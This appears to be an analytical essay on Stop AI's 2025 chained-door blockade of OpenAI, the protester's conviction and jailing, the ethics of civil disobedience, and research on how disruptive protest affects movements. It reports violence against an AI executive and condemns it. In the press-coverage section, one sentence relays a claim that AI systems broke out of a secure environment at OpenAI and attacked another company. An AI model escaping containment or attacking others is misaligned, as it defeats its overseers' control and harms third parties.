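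Reichstadter stated the first premise during his hunger strike outside Anthropic, saying that no AI company had a right to endanger “my life, my family's life, all of our lives” (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). David Krueger makes the same complaint with his image of a gun to everyone's head.

The reference to consent is important because Rawls thought civil disobedience should target clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote, and not disputes that depend on statistics and speculation. Dworkin similarly distinguished questions of principle from questions of policy. OpenAI's leaders and Kaufmyn agree that human extinction would be terrible. If they disagree only about how likely it is, the protesters are accusing the majority of a factual mistake, and a blockade provides no evidence about the facts. But if it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people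 who never agreed to it, there is an injustice even while the size of the risk is uncertain. The philosopher Robert Goodin rejected Dworkin's distinction as flimsy and arbitrary.

A critic can reply that people impose risks on each other all the time. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, and a city that let any pedestrian veto driving would have no traffic. This is a good objection to requiring everyone's individual consent. However, elected governments set speed limits, license drivers and require insurance, so the public has some control over the danger. In February 2025, no American legislature had decided how much extinction risk an AI company may impose. The rule that companies don't need permission for what is legal is much less attractive for a technology whose makers admit it could kill everyone than for an ordinary business.

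The premise is therefore plausible, though Stop AI overstates it. In its release, the group says researchers estimated a 19 percent chance that AGI would cause human extinction. That figure appears to be the mean answer to a survey question that also covered outcomes other than extinction, and the median answer was 10 percent. Even a one percent risk would justify a serious complaint, but it would support strict regulation as much as a permanent ban.

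#### Whether lawful means were inadequate

The second premise is the weakest. Rawls asks that protesters first make normal appeals in good faith and find the majority “immovable or apathetic”. He does not require them to exhaust every lawful option, since they could always write more letters.

King described four steps in a nonviolent campaign: establishing the facts, negotiating, preparing to suffer violence and jail without retaliating, and only then taking direct action. In Birmingham, merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs but mostly left them up or put them back. The organizers postponed their protests until after a mayoral election, then again until after the runoff. Many Black residents of Alabama could not vote.

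Stop AI began its blockades in September 2024, the year it was founded. No published account describes it negotiating with OpenAI or lobbying legislators first. Its founders had come from Pause AI, which campaigned lawfully, but that movement was little more than a year old. Kaufmyn could also vote. In August 2026, Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI urged Democracy Now! viewers to contact their lawmakers. He said that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the dangers of superintelligence and are often very concerned when they do. By his account, these politicians have not refused to listen to the argument, because they have not yet heard it.

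The best reply is again that politics may be too slow. King complained that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never", and Rawls accepted that in some extreme cases protesters need not try lawful methods first. Also, most people at risk live outside the United States and have no vote there, so Kaufmyn could say she was acting partly for them.

Urgency is a reason to spend less time on lawful methods, perhaps far less, but not to skip them. Kaufmyn's own later estimate of the danger allowed time for a year of serious lobbying, which would have made her case for the blockade much stronger.

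#### Proportion

The third premise is easier to defend. The blockade was brief, the office was closed, and nobody is known to have suffered more than inconvenience, which is trivial compared with the harm the protesters feared.

But proportion also requires people to choose the less harmful of two methods that would work about equally well. In a fire, protesters sitting in a doorway can get up, but a locked chain stays in place until someone unlocks or cuts it. An ordinary sit-in would have conveyed nearly the same message and led to nearly the same arrests, so Stop AI's blockade would have been easier to justify without the chain.

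#### Whether it might help

Almost anything *may* help, so the fourth premise is too weak as it stands. The justification, like the necessity defense, depends on how much more the blockade could achieve than a protest on the sidewalk.

Some philosophers think civil disobedience is justified only if it is likely to succeed, which seems too strict because it would condemn people in desperate situations for having poor odds. Rawls requires only that protesters design the act sensibly to advance their ends. Whether blockades do advance them depends on how they affect public opinion and recruitment, and Kaufmyn had little direct evidence about protests against AI in early 2025.

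The four premises together make a good case for protesting at OpenAI, and perhaps for an unlawful sit-in by people who had already tried lawful alternatives. They make a weaker case for what Stop AI did on February 22, because the group had hardly tried those alternatives and the chain added danger but little else.

### Whether anyone with a catastrophic belief could say the same

If the argument above justifies Kaufmyn's blockade, it seems to justify similar actions by many other people who believe that something terrible is about to happen. An opponent of abortion may believe that a clinic kills children every day, and someone else may believe that vaccines are a plot to poison the population. Each of them could make the same argument with a different first premise.

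Sincerity cannot show that the blockade was justified, since people who break the law for other causes may be just as sincere. *Citizenship and civil disobedience*, from civilresistance.info, calls an appeal to inner conviction alone "highly arbitrary". Rawls held that each citizen must decide for herself whether to disobey, but denied that she may decide as she pleases. He compared her to a scientist, who has no superior to tell her which theory is true but still has to weigh the evidence by standards that others accept.

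This test excludes the person who fears a vaccine plot but not Kaufmyn, because eminent researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies had said publicly that extinction was a real possibility. Stop AI's claim that extinction is more than 99 percent likely would fail the test, but she did not need that claim to pass.

The test does not exclude everyone we might like it to, such as opponents of abortion, who mostly disagree with their critics about morality rather than about facts that a scientist could check. Rawls accepted that if one group is justified in civil disobedience, so is any other group in relevantly similar circumstances. Anyone who defends Kaufmyn should therefore be prepared to defend some people whose causes they dislike. Rawls added that where many groups are justified, they should coordinate so that they don't overwhelm the public or damage respect for the law.

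Civil disobedience by every group with a serious grievance would be tolerable if it were limited to open, nonviolent acts by people who accept the penalty. A city where every such group blocked a door for an afternoon and then went to jail for a week would be irritating to live in, but it would not be in anarchy.

The argument for the blockade contains no such limit. Its third premise compares the harm of the protest with the harm it might prevent, and almost any act looks proportionate next to human extinction. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the accused man had written about AI's risk to humanity. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and other charges, and his lawyer called the attack a property crime, according to The Next Web's *He carried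 a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026). Whatever a jury decides, the four premises could be used to defend such an attack so easily that Stop AI should be concerned.

Stop AI promised never to turn violent, but it needs a reason to keep that promise that still holds as the stakes rise. One reason is that people have a right not to be burned in their homes, even if burning them would do some good. Another follows from Stop AI's own argument that nobody should build superintelligence because a mistake could never be corrected. Activists can also be mistaken, and although police can cut a protester's chain within minutes, nobody can undo a killing. Anyone who takes irreversible mistakes as seriously as Stop AI does should keep to protests that other people can reverse.

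### Jenkins, Tegmark and Holdo on the verdict

In her office's release on Kaufmyn's conviction, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins treated the case as one of public safety, which she called critical to “all of the other rights that we cherish”. She rightly thanked the police for fairly accommodating the protest, but the evidence summarized in the release did little to show that the blockade was dangerous.

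Jenkins could have made a better argument, which holds even if the blockade endangered no one. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt pointed out that trespass law applies to everyone, and that officials who excuse justified trespasses will sometimes excuse unjustified ones by mistake. Protesters also break the law in public, so if the authorities ignore them, other people may conclude that obeying the law is optional.

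Max Tegmark complained that Kaufmyn went to jail while the heads of AI companies did not, “even [though] they say their future products may cause human extinction”. This fails as a criticism of the prosecutors, because Kaufmyn had broken several laws and a district attorney cannot jail people for building AGI, which no legislature has made a crime.

Tegmark's argument is much stronger as a criticism of the law. California can jail someone for obstructing a doorway, but in February 2025 it had no comparable penalty for risking everyone's life by building a dangerous AI system. Someone who believes the trespass conviction was correct can still find this disparity hard to defend. The remedy would then be new legislation, not an acquittal.

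Holdo argues that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt, as well as a right. He draws on Clarissa Hayward, who holds that disruption forces people to confront injustices they would rather not know about. This is the most useful idea in his defense of Kaufmyn, because people who build, use or profit from AI have reasons to avoid thinking about its dangers, and they can ignore a leaflet more easily than a blocked door.

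Holdo presents the choice as one between disrupting AI and staying "docile and cooperative", but Kaufmyn could have protested from the sidewalk with a bullhorn without doing either. Holdo also overstates how much the philosophers he cites support him. He cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in favor of civil disobedience, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas reserved it for clear violations of accepted principles of justice and excluded ordinary matters of policy. He also cites Thomas Hobbes as a believer in the right to withdraw consent from a government. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes denied that subjects could depose their sovereign, though he allowed them to resist anyone who came to kill them.

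A judge can decide on a sentence without settling these disputes. Rawls thought that courts should take the civil character of a protest into account and reduce or even suspend the penalty. Dworkin thought that the government had a special responsibility to be lenient toward civil disobedients when this would not do much damage to other policies, and that prosecutors should generally avoid the most serious charges available. Jenkins's office charged only misdemeanors. Rawls might have preferred no penalty, but a week in custody is light by the standards of recent protest cases.

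The order to stay away from OpenAI is harder to justify on these principles. King wrote that a law can be “just on its face and unjust in its application”, and his example was a permit rule that officials used to stop peaceful protest. On February 22, the police left Kaufmyn free to protest on the sidewalk, so trespass law was not unjust in that way. But the order appears to have taken that freedom away.

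## Effects on the movement against advanced AI

Stop AI hoped that blocking OpenAI's doors would hinder the company, get the public's attention and attract recruits. Nothing suggests that it hindered OpenAI. Its effects on attention and recruitment are harder to judge, because public feeling about AI was changing for many other reasons between February 2025 and the end of 2026.

### Press coverage from June to August

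The trial attracted almost no press. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet at the press conference on June 1, 2026, and it described the poor turnout as normal for a Stop AI event. Kaufmyn said a lot of people were probably watching the livestream. After the verdict, Local News Matters ran a short report based on the prosecutor's announcement. When Kaufmyn announced her sentence at City Hall on June 22, about 20 supporters stood with her, no more than on the day the court called her case.

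Reporters became interested when she went to jail. The San Francisco Standard published its profile on August 14, The Guardian followed on August 16, and by August 18 IBTimes UK, ynet and the Middle Eastern site Al Bawaba had run the story with the word "first" in the headline. The last three do not seem to have done much reporting of their own. IBTimes UK and ynet used stock photographs, and Al Bawaba used a picture of protesters outside Elon Musk's trial in Oakland.

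Since 2024, Stop AI's organizers had looked forward to a trial as their chance to warn the public about the danger of advanced AI, but a leading AI researcher's testimony went almost unreported. The case made international news in August because Kaufmyn, who was 69, was going to jail for a week, although the conviction and the evidence had not changed since June.

The attention Kaufmyn drew could also give other opponents of advanced AI an audience. On August 19, Democracy Now! played a short recording of a call from Kaufmyn, who was in jail, after a host warned that it was a little hard to hear. The rest of the segment went to Connor Leahy, a lobbyist with ControlAI, who explained superintelligence at length and proposed making it a crime to build one. Stop AI could count this as a success, since Leahy wants something close to the ban it wants. But the program might well have invited him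 anyway, because he also discussed a recent incident in which, he said, AI systems had broken out of a secure environment at OpenAI and attacked another company.

### To City Hall and back to the company doors

At the June 22 press conference, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI had already begun demonstrating outside City Hall. She hoped to win over the whole Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature, and especially its president, Rafael Mandelman. According to Gazetteer SF, they met when she was a labor organizer at City College and he sat on its board, and he once came to her divorce party. It is unclear whether Mandelman or any other supervisor replied. District Attorney Jenkins's only public response to the case was to welcome the verdict.

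Legislators are a sensible target for a group that wants a new law. City supervisors cannot impose a national or worldwide ban, but they could pass a resolution urging Congress or the state to act. This would be a small gain, though more than the blockades are known to have won from any official.

Stop AI was protesting at a company's headquarters again on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. Police handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, who had not been deterred by Kaufmyn's conviction or his own time in jail.

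The crowd was about five times as large as the one at either of Kaufmyn's press conferences, but other factors explain its size better than her jail term does. The stock market debut gave people an obvious occasion to protest, and AI researchers joined other residents in the crowd, according to Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. The demonstration's message was also narrower than Stop AI's. It called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

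Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned over what Holdo describes as the company's lack of accountability. One of the developers who supported him monitored AI agents at OpenAI and put the risk of human extinction at 70 percent without serious regulation and a coordinated slowdown. Other researchers probably find a warning like that from inside a company more alarming than a week in jail for Kaufmyn, a retired teacher.

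Large protests had also begun before the trial. In early 2026, hundreds of people marched to the offices of AI companies including OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, which also covered a protest against OpenAI's work for the US military. Public opinion had been changing too. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2025 that 72 percent of people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation, up from 62 percent in 2023. An NBC News poll found that American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article connects this mood with worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, none of which depend on the trial.

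### Hunger strikes, a rally and a lawsuit

Other opponents of advanced AI chose tactics that did not involve blocking a door.

| Date | Action | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to October 2025 | Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic | That its chief executive meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to AI development | Press coverage, but no response in 30 days |
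| October 20, 2026 | "Freeze AI Now" rallies | A pause in development while Congress makes rules | Rallies across the country, but no pause |
| November 12, 2026 | Lawsuit by four nonprofits | A court-ordered limit on how capable AI systems may become | Too recent to judge |
| From November 23, 2026 | Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic | Any one of eight conditions | Day ten on December 2 |

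Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside DeepMind's offices in London at the same time. Trazzi stopped after about a week because he had fainted and two doctors advised him to stop, according to the SF Standard (2025). Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, but UnHerd reported that neither company responded.

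A meeting with Reichstadter would have taken an hour of the time of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Other people might also have concluded from it that fasting outside his office works. Amodei was never likely to accept Reichstadter's last demand, which was to call for an end to the technology his company sells.

Callender, who is 22, made his hunger strike easier for the company to end. His eight conditions include demands that Anthropic stop developing AI and put at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026). But he promised to stop if any one condition was met, and Anthropic could meet at least one by itself. The headline of TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) includes his request for a warning that "AI might kill everyone."

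He is also open about how he hopes to exert pressure. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) reports him saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go more than 40 days. He plans to go to OpenAI next. Forty days is dangerously long to go without food. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 survived between 46 and 73 days. Refusing food breaks no law and harms nobody else, but a hunger striker risks far more than Kaufmyn did.

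The October rally was legal and involved no risk. It was organized by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Activists took part in 50 cities and on college campuses. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office. Kaufmyn had drawn almost as many. The protesters at the October rally carried signs criticizing unelected technology companies and the water that data centers use. Irreplaceable launched in August, the month Kaufmyn went to jail, but this looks like a coincidence, since organizers usually need more than a few days to bring national unions together.

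Irreplaceable's education fund then joined Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits argue that the companies are making AI more capable without adequate safeguards to keep it under human control (Ngugi, 2026, *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*). Their legal team includes a former attorney general of New Jersey.

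The nonprofits filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where Kaufmyn was tried. The danger of AI is the subject of their case, while Kaufmyn could raise it only as a defense to criminal charges. If the companies fail to get the suit dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which is roughly what Kaufmyn's lawyers wanted from Sam Altman. But the suit may well be dismissed, because judges are usually reluctant to set policy for a whole industry, and an order limiting how capable a product may be would be very unusual.

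### Lobbying, lawful protest and disruption

Leahy thinks ignorance is the main obstacle, so he favors briefing lawmakers and getting citizens to write to them. Pause AI US also stays within the law, but it wants to mobilize large numbers of people. Felix de Simone, its organizing director, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause is already popular with Americans and that the group's job is to turn that support into action. He worries about AI becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Holly Elmore, who runs the group, has said that its protests are often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

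The policy researcher Anton Leicht would rather not have a popular movement. He expects it to fall for simplistic slogans and unworkable proposals, and he warns that it exposes reasonable organizations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, has a similar fear about alliances with the broader anti-AI public, and says the two sides barely understand each other on subjects such as the water use of data centers.

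Supporters of disruption think polite methods have been tried and haven't worked. Insiders helped bring about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded it. After attending a short, small Pause AI protest, Trazzi concluded that a company feels pressure only when people come every day and are "actually being annoying". David Krueger, who spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, wants direct nonviolent action now. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), argues that campaigners facing powerful interests give warnings, are ignored, and then turn to sit-ins and blockades.

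A related argument is that radicals change which policies seem thinkable. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* compares even an ingenious policy, passed under present political constraints, to a spiderweb in the path of a Boeing 747. On this view, a movement should demand a pause even if it would settle for less. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) takes Extinction Rebellion as its model and credits the group's 2019 Summer of Uprising with getting Britain's Parliament to speak of a "climate emergency". Parliament declared the emergency on May 1, before the summer protests in July, but the example may still hold because Extinction Rebellion had blocked roads and bridges in London that April.

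These people disagree partly because they are addressing different audiences. A lobbyist needs a few hundred legislators and their staff to take her seriously, while someone who chains a door wants the public to notice and may not mind if legislators disapprove. AI companies' employees are an important third audience, since some of them share the protesters' fears and could slow the work themselves.

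The November protest at Anthropic started an argument about how protesters should treat safety-minded employees. *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes the demonstrators for being much too friendly. Some signs were in-jokes for AI researchers, and one speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only self-improving AI. Tadepalli rejects the worry that harsher protest would alienate these employees, pointing to a graduate student strike Tadepalli helped organize at the University of California in 2022. Students liked their own professors and struck anyway, and the professors understood. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because the strikers wanted better treatment from the university, whereas Stop AI wants the employees' company to close.

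The AI safety movement has been remarkably cautious given that it expects an apocalypse, a gap that *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) examines. Some of the caution is principled. When people discussed Reichstadter's fast in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, one commenter argued that it would impress only those who already agreed, and reported the post to the moderators for fear that others would copy him. Another replied that effective altruists are far too quick to decide that such protests are useless. Both had a point. The first commenter was wrong about the audience, since the strike reached the general press, but the fear of further strikes was reasonable, since someone started another outside the same building a year later.

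### The fear of violence

The most serious objection to disruption is that it leads to violence. After Sam Kirchner's alleged threats in November 2025, Stop AI and Pause AI both condemned violence. About an hour after the Molotov cocktail attack on Altman's home in April 2026, police arrested the suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that some people online blamed "doomers", those who think AI threatens humanity's existence. It also points to a much broader hostility to AI that had been growing for years, over jobs, the environment and other issues.

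Nirit Weiss-Blatt blames the movement's rhetoric. If she is right, the lawful groups have a problem too, and avoiding blockades would not solve it, because a lobbyist, a professor or an AI company's own chief executive can also tell a frightened young man that AI will kill everyone. Blockades could add to the risk by accustoming people to breaking the law for the cause, or reduce it by giving desperate people something peaceful to do. Kirchner's case is consistent with either possibility, since he spent a year in nonviolent blockades before the alleged threats and nobody can know what he would have done without the blockades.

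Disruption could also discredit researchers who have nothing to do with it. Stuart Russell took this risk when he testified for Kaufmyn. It seems unlikely to have hurt him much, since OpenAI's lawyers had called him a "doomer" in the Musk case before her trial began. Less eminent researchers, and those who need the trust of people inside the companies, have more to lose from appearing beside someone charged with trespass.

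### Research on disruptive protest

Social scientists call a militant group's influence on its moderate allies the radical flank effect. It can help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look irrational.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on how a radical faction affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about factions of an animal rights movement or a climate movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate faction the same and varied the other faction's aims and methods. People supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

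If the result applies to AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent worldwide ban would do little to help its more moderate allies, but its blockades might help them. Chaining a door is mild compared with the tactics in the experiments, so the contrast with moderate groups would probably be weaker.

The best evidence from a real protest comes from Britain, where Just Stop Oil supporters disrupted the M25 motorway for several days in November 2022. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) reports surveys of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown were more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth.

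A rise of 2.6 points is about 37 people in that sample. There was no comparison group that missed the protest, and a United Nations climate summit was under way in the same weeks. The link with awareness makes it more plausible that the protest caused the rise, but people who started paying more attention to climate news would have heard more about both groups.

Militant protesters usually lose public support themselves. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that included blocking highways and vandalizing property. People supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself.

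Two of the same researchers worked on both sets of experiments, and the findings can be reconciled, because a militant group can make itself unpopular while making more moderate groups look sensible. Stop AI planned to recruit 3.5 percent of the population through blockades, but a radical flank effect would send those people to moderate groups instead. Stop AI might do most for its cause by remaining small and disliked, though that would be hard to ask of volunteers. The damage to the cause in Feinberg's experiments is a more serious worry, because it could hurt lobbyists as well as militants.

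Cathy Rogers, who worked on the M25 study, told Transformer about another British group, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked the group, and it declared that its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab, the research organization where Rogers works, credits it with making home insulation a much bigger issue, which moderate groups then used to win changes in policy. The roadblocks may have had that effect, but energy prices also soared in Britain from the autumn of 2021, when the roadblocks began, and doubled heating bills gave people another strong reason to think about insulation.

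Violent protest has a worse record than nonviolent protest. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests. Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. Nonviolent protests were especially effective at drawing sympathetic attention when the authorities or vigilantes attacked them. Kaufmyn's jailing attracted attention for a faintly similar reason, but a week in a county jail after a jury trial is much less severe than the use of police dogs against protesters in Birmingham.

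### How far the climate findings apply to AI

The greatest obstacle to applying the British result to the blockade is probably that the AI groups are less well known. A radical flank effect requires people to know about both the radicals and a moderate group they might prefer. Nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil by the end of 2022, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning there for half a century. Stop AI struggled to get more than one reporter to City Hall, and Pause AI and ControlAI are not widely known.

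Opinions about AI may also be easier to change than opinions about the climate, which most people formed long ago. If so, early protests could help or hurt the movement more than the climate studies suggest. A voter who first hears about extinction risk from a dignified retired teacher may take it more seriously than one who first hears about it from a news report on a firebombing.

Public reaction also depends on the kind of disruption. Just Stop Oil held up thousands of uninvolved drivers, while Stop AI chained the doors of a closed office, which gave the public little reason to be angry or even to notice. Polls about AI cannot show how people feel about such protests, because someone can dislike both the technology and people who block doors.

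Climate activists have learned more than AI activists about how prison affects a movement. Anna Holland, a jailed Just Stop Oil activist, told the British magazine Prospect that jail terms win sympathy because "it turns us into people". That matches what happened to Kaufmyn in August, although the magazine noted that the public still had a negative view of Just Stop Oil.

Long sentences also remove the people a group depends on. Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was ending its protests because it had achieved its demand for no new oil and gas licenses. But Index on Censorship reported that the group's last march had as many pictures of jailed activists as messages about the climate. A spokesperson, Mel Carrington, said that "all our most radical people are in prison". Kaufmyn's week in jail brought Stop AI publicity, and the group could manage without her for that long. Losing a full-time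 member for two years would do it far more harm, because it has only a handful of them.
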